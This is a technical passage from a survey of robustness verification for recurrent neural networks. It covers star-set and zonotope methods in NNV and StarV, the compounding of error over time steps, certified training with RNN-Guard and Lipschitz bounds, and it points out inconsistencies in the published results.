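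### Audio classifiers in NNV

Pal and Johnson verified three classifiers. The first is an LSTM that classifies noise as white, brown or pink. Its inputs are computer-generated, half-second recordings with only two features per frame, the centroid and slope of the frequency spectrum. It classifies every test recording correctly.

The other two classifiers use the Japanese Vowels dataset, in which nine men each pronounce two vowels in succession. Each recording has 7 to 29 frames of 12 coefficients. One classifier is an LSTM with 93.51 percent accuracy. The other, a CNN-LSTM, passes the sequence through convolutional filters before the LSTM and has 96.49 percent accuracy. The nine classes must be the speakers, since there are nine men and only two vowels, although Pal and Johnson call the classes vowels.

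The four perturbation patterns come from earlier work by Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson on time-series networks. They used star sets to verify convolutional networks for equipment health monitoring, which output a number instead of a class. A convolution is an affine map, so a star passes through it exactly, and their work did not need the rule for multiplying uncertain vectors that an LSTM layer requires.

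In the audio experiments, the perturbed entries can change by 50 to 90 percent of a mean value. The table shows the share of Japanese Vowels recordings that Pal and Johnson report as robust when every frame can change.

| Noise (% of mean) | LSTM, one feature | LSTM, all features | CNN-LSTM, one feature | CNN-LSTM, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.21 | 74.86 | 49.13 | 65.89 |
| 60 | 60.40 | 50.29 | 40.75 | 43.64 |
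| 70 | 50.29 | 27.17 | 34.68 | 18.78 |
| 80 | 43.93 | 13.01 | 30.63 | 3.17 |
| 90 | 39.02 | 8.38 | 26.58 | 0 |

When only one frame can change, the LSTM's share is 100 percent at every noise level, whether the noise affects one feature or all twelve. The CNN-LSTM's share stays at about 97 percent. Pal and Johnson do not say which frame they perturb. If it is the last one, its noise passes through only one LSTM step, and a 100 percent share would be much less impressive than if it were the first.

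On the noise classifier, the share falls as the noise level rises, from 98 to 63.33 percent with one frame perturbed and from 80.33 to 8.33 percent with all frames perturbed. The sharpest drop, from 71.67 to 25.67 percent, comes between noise levels of 60 and 70 percent with all frames perturbed. The shares are always the same whether one feature or both are perturbed. Pal and Johnson suggest that the first feature largely determines the class, so noise in the second makes no difference.

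These noise levels cannot be compared directly with the perturbation of 0.01 used to test Prover and GenBaB on digit images, because the units differ. The coefficients of a speech signal can be positive or negative, so their mean can be close to zero, and even a change of 90 percent of that mean may be small.

### Figures that do not fit together

At 50 percent noise, the LSTM's share is higher when all features can change (74.86 percent) than when only the first can (68.21 percent). This should not be possible if both tests permit the same change to the first feature, because a recording that is robust when all features can change is also robust when only the first can. The CNN-LSTM shows the same reversal at 50 and 60 percent, and also in the tests with one perturbed frame.

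The permitted changes may have differed between the two tests. Pal and Johnson define the noise as a percentage of each entry's actual value, but in the experiments they use a percentage of the mean, without saying which entries they average. If they averaged over different entries in the two tests, the first feature could have been allowed to vary less when all features were perturbed. The columns would then not be comparable, which would undermine their conclusion that perturbing all features does more damage than perturbing one. A relaxed verifier could also produce such a reversal, because looser input ranges occasionally lead it to choose better lines, but an exact verifier, which Pal and Johnson say they used, could not.

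A second question is which recordings the CNN-LSTM's percentages cover. Out of 370 test recordings, the LSTM classifies 346 correctly and the CNN-LSTM 357. Pal and Johnson say they tested only correctly classified recordings, yet the percentages for both networks correspond to whole numbers out of 346. The 65.89 percent in the table, for example, is 228 out of 346, while no whole number out of 357 gives that percentage. They may have used the LSTM's list of correct recordings for both networks. If so, some recordings that the CNN-LSTM misclassifies even without noise would count as failures, which might explain why 11 recordings fail at every noise level with one perturbed feature in one frame.

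The running times are also surprisingly short. Pal and Johnson report that verifying the LSTM on all the Japanese Vowels recordings took about one second in total on a laptop processor, or 3 milliseconds per recording. A star verifier that computes every range exactly must solve about ten linear programs per hidden unit at each step. For a layer of only ten units reading seven frames, that is about 700 linear programs, too many to solve in 3 milliseconds. Either the verifier used quick range estimates, or the reported figure is not a total.

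The time also hardly depends on the perturbation pattern. A recording of 20 frames has one uncertain entry in the smallest pattern and 240 in the largest, and each uncertain entry should add a predicate variable to the star. Fixed overheads could outweigh the difference when each recording takes so little time. Pal and Johnson write that running times tend to rise with the noise level, but their tables show no such trend. They leave the odd timings for future work.

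### Testing the printed product rule

Of the star operations in Pal and Johnson's LSTM step, only the elementwise product is their own addition. For two stars with centres $c_1, c_2$, bases $V_1, V_2$ and predicates $P_1, P_2$, they define the product as the star with

$$\bar c = c_1 \odot c_2, \qquad \bar V = \begin{bmatrix} V_1 & 0\\ 0 & V_2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \bar P = \begin{bmatrix} P_1 & 0\\ 0 & P_2\end{bmatrix}.$$

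If each factor has $n$ entries, the centre also has $n$ but the basis vectors have $2n$, so one cannot add the basis vectors to the centre.

The definition also equates the result with the set of all products, but no rule could make this true in general. Let the first star be the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$ and the second the points $(1, \beta)$, with both weights in $[-1, 1]$. Their products are the points $(\alpha, \alpha\beta)$, which fill two triangles that touch at the origin. This set contains $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ but not their midpoint $(0, 1)$, so it is not convex, and no star with linear constraints equals it. A star can still contain it, which is enough for a sound verifier.

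The printed rule has the right constant term, but it does not scale each basis by the other set's centre, and it omits the quadratic term.

Placing the bases side by side, as in a Minkowski sum, makes the dimensions match. The product of two independent numbers in $[1, 3]$ then becomes $4 + \alpha + \beta$, which ranges over $[2, 6]$. The true range is $[1, 9]$, so the rule misses reachable values at both ends. A more charitable reading also scales each basis by the other factor's centre but still omits the quadratic term. The table compares both readings with the true range, including for two products typical of an LSTM.

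| Factors | True range | Bases side by side | Bases scaled by centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[1, 3]$ and $[1, 3]$ | $[1, 9]$ | $[2, 6]$ | $[0, 8]$ |
| Forget gate $[0.5, 0.9]$, cell state $[2, 3]$ | $[1, 2.7]$ | $[1.05, 2.45]$ | $[0.9, 2.6]$ |
| Input gate $[0.4, 0.6]$, candidate $[0.6, 0.8]$ | $[0.24, 0.48]$ | $[0.15, 0.55]$ | $[0.23, 0.47]$ |

The second row is enough to produce a false certificate. If the margin is 2.6 minus the product, placing the bases side by side gives a smallest margin of 0.15, so the verifier returns "robust". But when the forget gate is 0.9 and the cell state is 3, the margin is −0.1 and the network gives the wrong answer.

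In the third row, the side-by-side rule gives a range that is wide enough. This is always so when both factors lie in $[-1, 1]$. Write the factors as $a$ and $b$, with centres $a_0$ and $b_0$ and half-widths $r_a$ and $r_b$. Then

$$|ab - a_0b_0| = |(a - a_0)\,b + a_0\,(b - b_0)| \le r_a + r_b.$$

Two of the three products in an LSTM step meet this condition because gate and tanh outputs stay within $[-1, 1]$. The product of the forget gate and the previous cell state does not, because the cell state can grow beyond 1.

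Even when every range is wide enough, the rule can get the relation between two entries wrong. Suppose two gate entries both equal $0.5 + 0.1\alpha$, and the corresponding candidate entries are exactly 0.8 and 0. The true products are $0.4 + 0.08\alpha$ and 0, so their difference varies between 0.32 and 0.48. The side-by-side rule gives $0.4 + 0.1\alpha$ and $0.1\alpha$, whose difference is always 0.4. If a later layer subtracts the two entries, the verifier uses this fixed value for a quantity that varies, and can again return a false certificate. The simple zonotope rule and the McCormick inequalities avoid these errors.

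### The printed rule and the released code

The printed rule is unsound, but the published certificates may still be valid, because they come from code, which Pal and Johnson released in NNV's public repository. For a layer with more than one unit, the code must do something the paper does not describe, because following the definition literally would mean adding vectors of different lengths, which would stop the program with an error. If the code uses a sound rule, the certificates may be valid and the definition may just be misprinted, but if it uses either of the repaired readings, the certificates guarantee nothing.

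A small test of the code would rule out both unsound readings. The test would pass two independent stars, each ranging over $[1, 3]$, to the product routine and check that the result contains both 1 and 9. Pal and Johnson report no attacks on the recordings that the tool certified. Such attacks would be another useful check, because a single misclassified sequence within the permitted noise would disprove a certificate.

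Pal and Johnson say they used "exact-star" analysis for all three classifiers. That label cannot be right for an LSTM with sigmoid gates and tanh, because a finite collection of stars cannot represent those functions exactly. Recordings without a certificate are therefore "unknown" and may still be robust. The final check also loses precision because it bounds each score separately.

### Sparse stars

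A star verifier for gated layers also has a memory problem, because it must keep the predicate variables and constraints that each step adds. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* credits sparse star sets with making star methods for recurrent networks more scalable, and cites a 2025 journal article by Choi, Li and colleagues, *Reachability analysis of recurrent neural networks*. Tran and colleagues list that article's method among those StarV reimplements, and they apply sparse stars to an LSTM and a GRU.

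A sparse star describes the same kind of set as an ordinary star but stores the constraint matrix in compressed sparse column format, which records only the non-zero entries and their positions. It also eliminates what Tran and colleagues call dependent basis vectors.

Recurrent networks suit this format well. After a relaxed LSTM step, each entry of the hidden state is one new predicate variable. The basis columns of all older variables are zero, so the verifier does not need to store those columns. The older variables affect the hidden state only through the constraints that link them to the newer ones.

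Most coefficients in those constraints are also zero. Consider an LSTM with 32 hidden units that reads 20 frames of 12 perturbed features, and a verifier that bounds each gate product with one pair of planes. Each step adds 192 constraints and 108 variables, three for each unit and one for each feature. After 20 steps there are about 2,160 variables and 3,840 constraints, so a full matrix has 8.3 million entries. But a constraint at step $t$ involves only the 32 variables of the previous hidden state, the 12 variables of the new frame, and at most three more for the cell state and the product. Each row therefore has at most 47 non-zero entries, or about 2 percent of the row. The size of a full matrix grows with the square of the sequence length, while the number of non-zero entries grows linearly.

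Tran and colleagues also use a sparse format for image networks. On one image task with the large network VGG16, the sparse sets needed at most 38.91 megabytes, compared with up to 0.59 gigabytes for the dense ones. On small digit classifiers, the analysis proved the same number of images robust with either format, but the sparse version was often slower, by a factor of almost three in one case. Sparse storage is therefore likely to help with recurrent networks that have long sequences or wide layers, but it may slow down the analysis of short sequences.

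### Removing old variables

The number of predicate variables still grows with sparse storage, so StarV can also remove them according to their depth, using a setting called DR. Tran and colleagues do not define depth in the StarV paper. It probably means how many layers or steps ago the verifier introduced a variable, so DR = 1 would keep only recent ones.

Removing a variable is sound if the remaining set still contains every reachable state. The simplest way is to delete the variable and every constraint that mentions it. This can only make the set larger, but it loses dependencies between the remaining variables. Suppose two hidden entries both equal $\tanh x$ for the same $x \in [-1, 1]$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the true difference is 0. With the star's lines for tanh, each entry lies within 0.088 of $0.850x$, so the difference is at most 0.176 in absolute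 value. If the verifier deletes $x$ and these lines, the only remaining bounds place each entry in $[-0.762, 0.762]$, and the bound on the difference rises to 1.523.

A verifier could instead first derive the constraints that the deletion would lose, such as the bound of 0.176 in this example. Doing this for every removed variable can create very many new constraints, which would defeat the purpose of removing variables.

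### Results on an LSTM and a GRU

StarV treats each combination of activations and products in a gated layer as one operation, which Tran and colleagues call a 3D geometric approach. POPQORN, Cert-RNN and Prover appear to use the same idea for their planes. The StarV paper describes the relaxation only in words, so readers have to check its formulas, on which soundness depends, in the code.

The experiment uses two classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, an LSTM called L15 and a GRU called G15. The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ applies to each of the first two frames. Tran and colleagues compare several settings of StarV with POPQORN and with auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN:

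- With linear programs for the ranges, sparse stars proved the most inputs robust on both networks. At small $\varepsilon$, auto_LiRPA proved as many, but it fell behind as $\varepsilon$ grew.
- With quick range estimates, sparse stars proved fewer inputs than with linear programs. On the LSTM at $\varepsilon = 0.025$, they still proved more than auto_LiRPA.
- With quick estimates and DR = 1, they proved the fewest of the sparse-star settings and needed less memory.
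- POPQORN was the most conservative method overall.

The good result for quick estimates is unexpected because they amount to interval arithmetic on the hidden state. After a relaxed step, each hidden entry is a single new variable, so a quick estimate of the next pre-activation uses only the separate bounds on those entries. However, the verifier uses these ranges only to place its planes. The star keeps the constraints from earlier steps, and the final check on the scores can use all of them. If it does, it recovers some of the dependencies missing from the ranges, which may be why this setting did so well.

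POPQORN came last, which is consistent with its weaker results against Prover. The auto_LiRPA result is less informative about the strongest competing methods, because Tran and colleagues used the library without the splitting that GenBaB adds. Comparing the star-set method with GenBaB on the same networks, with a time limit for both, would show whether linear programs or splitting makes better use of the extra computation.

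The experiment covers only one network of each kind and perturbs only two frames. The experiments on Prover's speech classifiers and the Japanese Vowels recordings perturb many more.

### Recurrent layers in NNV and StarV

NNV's best-documented recurrent method is the exact and relaxed ReLU analysis for plain recurrent layers, which Tran and colleagues designed in 2023 to work with NNV. In June 2024, the toolbox's overview, verivital's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, listed this work and the work on time-series networks among its methods. The overview also mentioned a folder of recurrent examples, but it did not name LSTM or GRU layers or include the audio work in its list of papers. LSTM support in NNV therefore depends mainly on Pal and Johnson's extension.

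| | NNV | StarV |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent layers | Exact and relaxed stars | Supported |
| LSTM layers | Pal and Johnson's extension, with an unsound printed product rule | Sparse stars, relaxation of whole gate products |
| GRU layers | Not listed in the 2024 overview | Sparse stars, relaxation of whole gate products |
| Language | MATLAB | Python |

A published NNV result is best repeated with the matching version of the toolbox. verivital keeps the code for publications in a submissions folder and tags the toolbox versions for some of them, because later changes may alter the results.

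StarV offers exact, approximate and relaxed analysis, but exact analysis cannot be applied to LSTM or GRU layers with sigmoid and tanh. The tool's main novelty is the probabilistic star, whose weights follow a truncated Gaussian distribution. Tran and colleagues use it to compute how likely a network is to violate a property, which is more informative than "not robust" when violations are rare. Probabilistic stars also require piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, so StarV can certify an LSTM or GRU but cannot compute the probability that it fails. Tran and colleagues plan to extend the tool's temporal logic, which expresses requirements such as "always" and "eventually", to recurrent networks.

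## How the error builds up over time steps

In the one-unit LSTM, interval arithmetic put the upper bound on the new cell state 0.352 too high. The next time step multiplies that bound by a forget gate and adds its own uncertainty. Over a long sequence, the excess can shrink or grow, depending on how much of the old uncertainty each step keeps.

### From one width to the next

Let the width $w$ of a quantity be its upper bound minus its lower bound. To bound the width of the forget term, take two possible values $f, f'$ of the forget gate and two possible values $c, c'$ of the old cell state:

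$$fc - f'c' = f\,(c - c') + c'\,(f - f').$$

If $\bar f$ is the largest possible forget gate and $C$ the largest absolute value of the old cell state, then

$$w(fc) \;\le\; \bar f\, w(c) + C\, w(f).$$

For a forget gate in $[0.5, 0.9]$ and a cell state in $[2, 3]$, the first term is 0.9 and the second is 1.2. The uncertainty in the gate therefore contributes more than the existing uncertainty in the cell state, because it is multiplied by a large cell state. The inequality holds for both interval arithmetic and the simple zonotope rule.

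The other parts of the step follow in the same way. Sigmoid has a slope of at most ¼ and tanh a slope of at most 1, and neither a gate nor a tanh output exceeds 1 in absolute value. For a single unit with one input feature, this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
w(f_t) &\le \tfrac14\big(|u_f|\,w(h_{t-1}) + 2\varepsilon|w_f|\big),\\
w(i_t g_t) &\le \bar i\, w(g_t) + w(i_t),\\
w(h_t) &\le \bar o\, w(c_t) + w(o_t),
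\end{aligned}$$

where $u_f$ and $w_f$ are the forget gate's weights on the hidden state and the frame. The old cell state thus affects the new one twice, directly through the forget gate and indirectly through the hidden state, which enters every pre-activation.

Suppose the input and output gates are fixed at 0.5, the forget gate never exceeds 0.8 and the cell state never exceeds 2. The forget gate and the candidate each weight the frame by 1 and the hidden state by $u$. Collecting the terms gives

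$$w_t \;\le\; (0.8 + 0.5u)\,w_{t-1} + 2\varepsilon.$$

This has the form $w_t = a\,w_{t-1} + b$. Starting from a known state, $w_0 = 0$, the width after $T$ steps is

$$w_T = b\,(1 + a + \dots + a^{T-1}) = b\,\frac{a^T - 1}{a - 1} \qquad (a \ne 1).$$

A recurrent weight of $u = 0.2$ gives $a = 0.9$, and $u = 0.6$ gives $a = 1.1$.

| Steps | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1b | 5b | 6.1b |
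| 10 | 6.5b | 10b | 15.9b |
| 20 | 8.8b | 20b | 57.3b |
| 40 | 9.9b | 40b | 442.6b |

With $a = 0.9$, the width never exceeds $10b$, however long the sequence. With $a = 1.1$, the width after 20 steps is already more than six times the width with $a = 0.9$. The forget gate's upper bound is 0.8 in both cases, so a forget gate below 1 is not enough to keep the bounds narrow.

### Wider inputs make looser relaxations

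The factor $a$ isn't constant in practice. It depends on $\bar f$ and $C$, and both increase as the ranges widen. The relaxations also get worse. For tanh, the half-width of the chord band grows much faster than the range it covers:

| Range of the pre-activation | Half-width of the chord band | As a share of the range's half-width |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 0.0019 | 0.8% |
| ±0.5 | 0.014 | 2.8% |
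| ±1 | 0.082 | 8.2% |
| ±2 | 0.283 | 14.1% |

For small ranges, doubling the range makes the error about seven times as large. The simple product rule adds an error equal to the product of the two half-widths, so doubling both factors' ranges quadruples it. A wide hidden state widens the next pre-activations, which loosens the relaxations, and the looser relaxations widen the next hidden state.

A quadratic term is enough to show the effect. Take

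$$w_t = 0.8\,w_{t-1} + 0.5\,w_{t-1}^2 + b.$$

If $b = 0.015$, the width approaches 0.1 and stays there. If $b = 0.03$, it grows without limit, reaching 0.28 after 20 steps, 0.51 after 30 and more than 6 after 38. Doubling the perturbation therefore makes the analysis useless, but a test with only ten steps would have shown little sign of the problem. In a real LSTM, saturation keeps the hidden state's width from exceeding 2, but the cell state has no such fixed limit.

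Splitting ranges can slow this growth. Lin and Hong split the pre-activations that most influence the result, in time order, because a tighter range at an early step tightens the later ones. After each split they recompute the bounds for all later steps, which GenBaB does not do. To measure the benefit, they increased $\varepsilon$ in steps of 0.001 until the method without splitting failed, then retried that $\varepsilon$ with splitting.

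Splitting recovered a smaller share of certificates as sequences got longer. For a plain tanh network with 64 hidden units on CIFAR-10, it recovered 30 of 50 certificates at 8 frames, 15 at 12, 11 at 24 and 4 at 32. For an LSTM with 16 units on MNIST, it recovered 23 of 27 failed sequences at 1 frame, 32 of 43 at 2, 24 of 50 at 4 and 8 of 50 at 7. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to a fixed budget of splits, which removes a smaller share of the total error in longer sequences. The gains may also be small, since a recovered certificate can mean an increase of only 0.001 in the certified $\varepsilon$.

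### One perturbed frame or all of them

The recursion also shows how much each frame contributes. If only frame $k$ can change, it adds a width of $b$ at step $k$, and each later step multiplies this by $a$, so the final width is $a^{T-k}b$. With 20 frames and $a = 0.9$, the first frame contributes $0.14b$ and the last one $b$. With $a = 1.1$, the first frame contributes $6.1b$. The contributions of all the frames add up to the values in the first table.

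Ryou and colleagues found the second pattern when they perturbed one slice of an MNIST image at a time. With both versions of Prover and with POPQORN, the certified radius was smaller for early slices than for late ones. They attribute this to accumulated approximation error, but slices from different parts of an image also contain different amounts of ink, so part of the difference may come from the data.

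Certifying each frame separately does not certify the whole sequence. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 1 and each of ten frames can change it by up to 0.2. One frame alone can reduce the margin only to 0.8, but all ten together can reduce it to −1.

Zhang and colleagues built RNN-Guard around this difference. Their multi-frame threat model is the usual box around the whole sequence, with an attacker who knows the whole network. The one-frame model is the union of $T$ smaller sets, one for each frame, all contained in that box. A multi-frame certificate therefore implies all the one-frame certificates, but not the other way round, so RNN-Guard starts its pair of zonotopes from the full box.

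Zhang and colleagues call this the first certified defence against multi-frame attacks, although two earlier verification methods, POPQORN and Prover, had already certified images with all frames perturbed. The frames in Zhang and colleagues' method are word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Most vectors inside the permitted box do not correspond to any word, and the vector for a replacement word may lie outside it. The certificates therefore do not cover word substitution in general, which Zhang and colleagues leave for future work.

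### Real sensitivity and added error

A wide output set can mean that the network is sensitive or that the method is loose. The two can even move in opposite directions. Take a plain layer with two hidden units and the recurrent matrix

$$U = 0.636\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which rotates the hidden state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9. Ignore the frames, and assume that the states are small enough for tanh to be almost linear. If the initial states fill a square with half-width $r$, the true set after 20 steps is a square with half-width $0.12r$. Interval arithmetic encloses the rotated square in a new upright box at every step, which multiplies the half-width by about 1.27 each time. After 20 steps it reports $124r$.

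All of that growth comes from repeatedly enclosing the set in a box, and is known in the dynamical systems literature as the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it because its generators rotate with the set, so the result is exact.

Nobody knows the true set for a real network, but a verifier gives an upper bound on how far the output can move, and any permitted sequence, such as one found by an attack, gives a lower bound. In the POPQORN experiments on MNIST, the gap between these bounds widened as the sequences got longer.

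The lower bound is only useful if the search for bad sequences is good. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) compared two ways of estimating the Lipschitz constant on 100 plain tanh networks trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. Ten million random pairs of inputs always gave a lower estimate than a gradient search from five starting points. The difference grew with the length of the sequence, because bad sequences are rare and are easier to miss when sequences are longer.

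In the worst pairs the search found, the two 100-step sequences differed only near the end. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained these networks to be stable, so the effect of an early change fades. A verifier whose bounds behave as if $a$ were above 1 would wrongly rank the early frames as the most dangerous.

### Certified training

Zhang and colleagues also used RNN-Guard to train networks. Ordinary training lowers the classification error on the given sequences. Certified training also computes the output set for each sequence's permitted perturbations, finds the largest error in that set, and minimises a weighted combination of this worst-case error and the ordinary one.

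The results below are for a 32-unit LSTM that classifies movie reviews, with every frame perturbed by up to $\varepsilon = 0.03$. PGD is a standard attack that follows the gradient and returns to the permitted box after each move. The adaptive attack searches over many combinations of attack methods. Each column shows the percentage of reviews on which that attack failed.

| Training | Accuracy | Certified | PGD failed | Adaptive attack failed | Seconds per epoch |
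|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.24 | 0.41 | 44.70 | 30.32 | 9 |
| On PGD attacks | 75.95 | 0.65 | 62.14 | 46.89 | 153 |
| Cert-RNN | 74.61 | 0.69 | 36.19 | 23.21 | 14,393 |
| RNN-Guard | 73.94 | 65.29 | 67.61 | 56.80 | 3,487 |

For the standard network, the gap between the certified share and the PGD result is 44 percentage points, so the verification results give almost no information about the network's robustness. Certified training reduces the gap to 2 points. The number of reviews that survive PGD also rises, but by much less than the number of certificates. Certified training penalises width in the output set, whether it comes from the network or the relaxations, so it favours networks for which the verifier's bounds stay narrow.

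Zhang and colleagues report that, on each network they tested, their training method gives a certified share 15 to 68 points higher than the best of the other methods. It also lowers accuracy, by about one point for the LSTM in the table but from 75.00 to 67.58 percent for a plain network with 32 units. On Yelp reviews, the accuracy of an LSTM with 32 units falls from 79.83 to 72.39 percent, and one pass through the training data takes almost 13 hours instead of 140 seconds. The certified share of that LSTM at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ is 66.39 percent. In the comparison between RNN-Guard's pair of zonotopes and a single one, the certified share is only 27.37 percent for a network with exactly the same accuracy, so the comparison probably used the same network with a larger $\varepsilon$.

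The adaptive results contradict the certificates. RNN-Guard certifies 65.29 percent of reviews, but the adaptive attack fails on only 56.80 percent. If both tests used the same reviews and the same permitted perturbations, at least 8 percent of the reviews were both certified and successfully attacked, which is impossible if the certificates are sound. The same conflict appears in all eight networks trained with RNN-Guard and tested with the adaptive attack. The gap is largest on a dataset of toxic comments, where 76.41 percent are certified but the attack fails on only 36.56 percent. The conflict also appears in a plain network trained on PGD attacks, where the figures are 49.82 and 29.54 percent, so certified training alone does not explain it.

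Zhang and colleagues say the settings were the same and treat the adaptive results as confirmation of the method. The attack tool, which they customised for their input data, may have produced inputs outside the permitted box, or the two tests may have used different reviews. The certifier may also be unsound. Checking whether each successful attack lies within $\varepsilon$ of a certified review would settle the question. Until someone does this, the certified shares provide weaker evidence than a proof should.

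### More variables at every step

A method that keeps all the shared weights avoids the wrapping effect but stores more at every step. For the 32-unit LSTM from the sparse-star example, a zonotope verifier that bounds each gate product with one pair of parallel planes also reaches about 2,160 generators after 20 steps. The verifier multiplies all of them in every affine map, and the total work grows with the square of the sequence length. A star's linear programs have about twenty times as many variables at step 20 as at step 1. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, *Cert-RNN* could not train several of the larger networks because it ran out of time or graphics memory.

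The usual measure of a zonotope's size is its order, the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. The hidden and cell states in this example together have 64 entries, so the order after 20 steps is about 34. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) points out that the order keeps increasing whenever each step adds a new disturbance. Order reduction replaces the zonotope with one that has fewer generators and still contains it, so a safety proof remains valid.

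Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, divide the common reduction methods into two kinds. Boxing keeps some generators and encloses the rest, $g_1, \dots, g_s$, in a box with half-widths

$$|g_1| + |g_2| + \dots + |g_s|,$$

taken entry by entry. The box needs only one generator per dimension. Suppose two hidden entries both equal $0.5 + 0.1\epsilon$. Their generator is $(0.1, 0.1)$, and boxing replaces it with $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. Neither entry's range changes, but the difference between them, which was always 0, now ranges over $[-0.2, 0.2]$. The loss has no effect on any range until a later matrix combines the two entries.

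Absorption instead lengthens the generators that remain. It selects a basis $G^*$ of $n$ independent generators, writes each surplus generator as $g = G^*v$, and multiplies basis vector $i$ by $1 + |v_i|$. With the basis $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.1)$, the surplus generator $(0.02, 0.02)$ is a fifth of the first basis vector, so absorbing it gives $(0.12, 0.12)$ and adds no over-approximation. The generator $(0.02, 0)$ is the sum of a tenth of each basis vector, so absorbing it lengthens both and unnecessarily widens the range of the second entry. Boxing does better here because this generator already lies along an axis.

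RAZeR chooses between the two for each generator according to the matrix $M$ that the next step will apply. For boxing, the extra width after that step is

$$\big\|\,|M|\,|g|\,\big\|_1 - \|Mg\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. With the rotation matrix above as $M$ and $g = (0.1, 0.1)$, this cost is 0.127, half of the total width after boxing. For $(0.1, 0)$ it is 0. In a recurrent layer, the next matrix is $U$ followed by the slopes of the activation functions, so a verifier could estimate $M$ in advance.

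Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR on eleven nonlinear dynamical systems, not on recurrent networks. It gave tighter sets than the best of four established methods in almost every case and took 10 percent longer on average. Some runs with the established methods failed because the sets grew uncontrollably. RAZeR did worse on two families of systems, probably because its estimate of the next matrix was inaccurate. LSTM gates change the effective matrix at every step, so the estimate could also be inaccurate for LSTMs.

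Stars need other methods because their constraints link the weights. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) makes the same point about constrained zonotopes. Replacing a whole star with its bounding box is always sound and keeps the representation small, but each replacement brings back the wrapping effect.

### Comparing the scores at the end

Some verifiers lose more precision at the last step by comparing separate ranges for the scores. For a zonotope, this loss has an exact formula. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the coefficients of weight $i$ in the correct class's score and a rival's. Separate ranges subtract $|p_i| + |q_i|$ from the margin for each weight, while the joint calculation subtracts only $|p_i - q_i|$. The difference is

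$$|p_i| + |q_i| - |p_i - q_i| = \begin{cases}2\min(|p_i|, |q_i|) & \text{if } p_i \text{ and } q_i \text{ have the same sign,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the scores are $1 + 0.3\epsilon_1 + 0.1\epsilon_2$ and $0.5 + 0.2\epsilon_1 - 0.1\epsilon_2$. Their separate ranges, $[0.6, 1.4]$ and $[0.2, 0.8]$, overlap by 0.2, so they only show that the margin is at least $-0.2$. Subtracting the scores first gives a margin of $0.5 + 0.1\epsilon_1 + 0.2\epsilon_2$, which is at least 0.2, so the input is robust. The bound from the separate ranges is 0.4 lower entirely because it ignores that $\epsilon_1$ moves both scores in the same direction. In a longer sequence, more weights affect both scores, so this loss tends to grow as well.

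Avoiding it costs almost nothing. The margin is an affine function of the final hidden state,

$$s_j - s_k = (W_{s,j} - W_{s,k})\,h_T + b_{s,j} - b_{s,k},$$

where $W_{s,j}$ is row $j$ of the output matrix. Lin and Hong's method starts a backward pass from each class's row and substitutes linear bounds until only the frames remain. Starting from the difference of two rows instead would bound the margin directly, with one pass per rival. Separate passes can also use the upper line of a relaxation for one score and the lower line for the other, although both scores depend on the same neuron. In their example, where the unsplit bounds fell short by only 0.03, bounding the margin might have made the split unnecessary.

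Ryou and colleagues, RNN-Guard and *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* all check margins. Checking margins preserves only the dependencies still in the set at the end. If an earlier step replaced the hidden state with a box, the scores no longer share the original weights.

### Lipschitz bounds

A different approach is to bound how far apart two runs of the network can get, without computing a set of hidden states at each step. For a plain layer with tanh or ReLU, the distance between two hidden states satisfies

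$$\|\Delta h_t\|_2 \;\le\; \|U\|_2\,\|\Delta h_{t-1}\|_2 + \|W\|_2\,\|\Delta x_t\|_2,$$

where $\Delta$ marks the difference between the two runs and $\|U\|_2$ is the most that $U$ can stretch any vector. This is the width recursion again, with $a = \|U\|_2$. For the rotation example $a$ is 0.9, while intervals gave 1.27.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer get a tighter bound by considering all the steps at once. They unroll the network for a fixed number of steps and use the fact that tanh never has a slope below 0 or above 1. If $\Delta v$ is the difference between two pre-activations and $\Delta\phi$ the difference between the outputs, then

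$$\Delta\phi\,\Delta v - (\Delta\phi)^2 \ge 0.$$

Each neuron at each step gives one such inequality. The method multiplies neuron $i$'s inequality by a number $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and looks for the smallest $\rho$ such that

$$\|\Delta y\|_2^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta\text{input}\|_2^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\big(\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta v_i - (\Delta\phi_i)^2\big) \;\le\; 0$$

for every choice of the differences. The sum is never negative for a real pair of runs, so $\|\Delta y\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta\text{input}\|_2^2$, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a valid Lipschitz bound. Finding the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem whose constraint is on the eigenvalues of a matrix.

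On the water-tank networks, the certified bound was less than 1 percent above the largest value found by gradient search for one time step, and about 30 percent above it for long sequences. The true constant lies between the two. The gap eventually stopped growing as sequences got longer, which suggests the method's error does not grow without limit on these networks. Restricting the inputs to their normal range lowered the bound by only 1.1 percent on average.

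The method assumes a plain recurrent layer. It does not extend to an LSTM or GRU, because these multiply uncertain quantities and a limit on the slope of a single-variable function does not cover a product. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained their networks until $\|U\|_2$ was below 1, because without stability the Lipschitz constant may keep growing as sequences get longer. Although no error passes through a sequence of separate relaxations, the problem still grows with sequence length. For 32 units, 12 features and 20 frames, the constraint involves a matrix with 912 rows.

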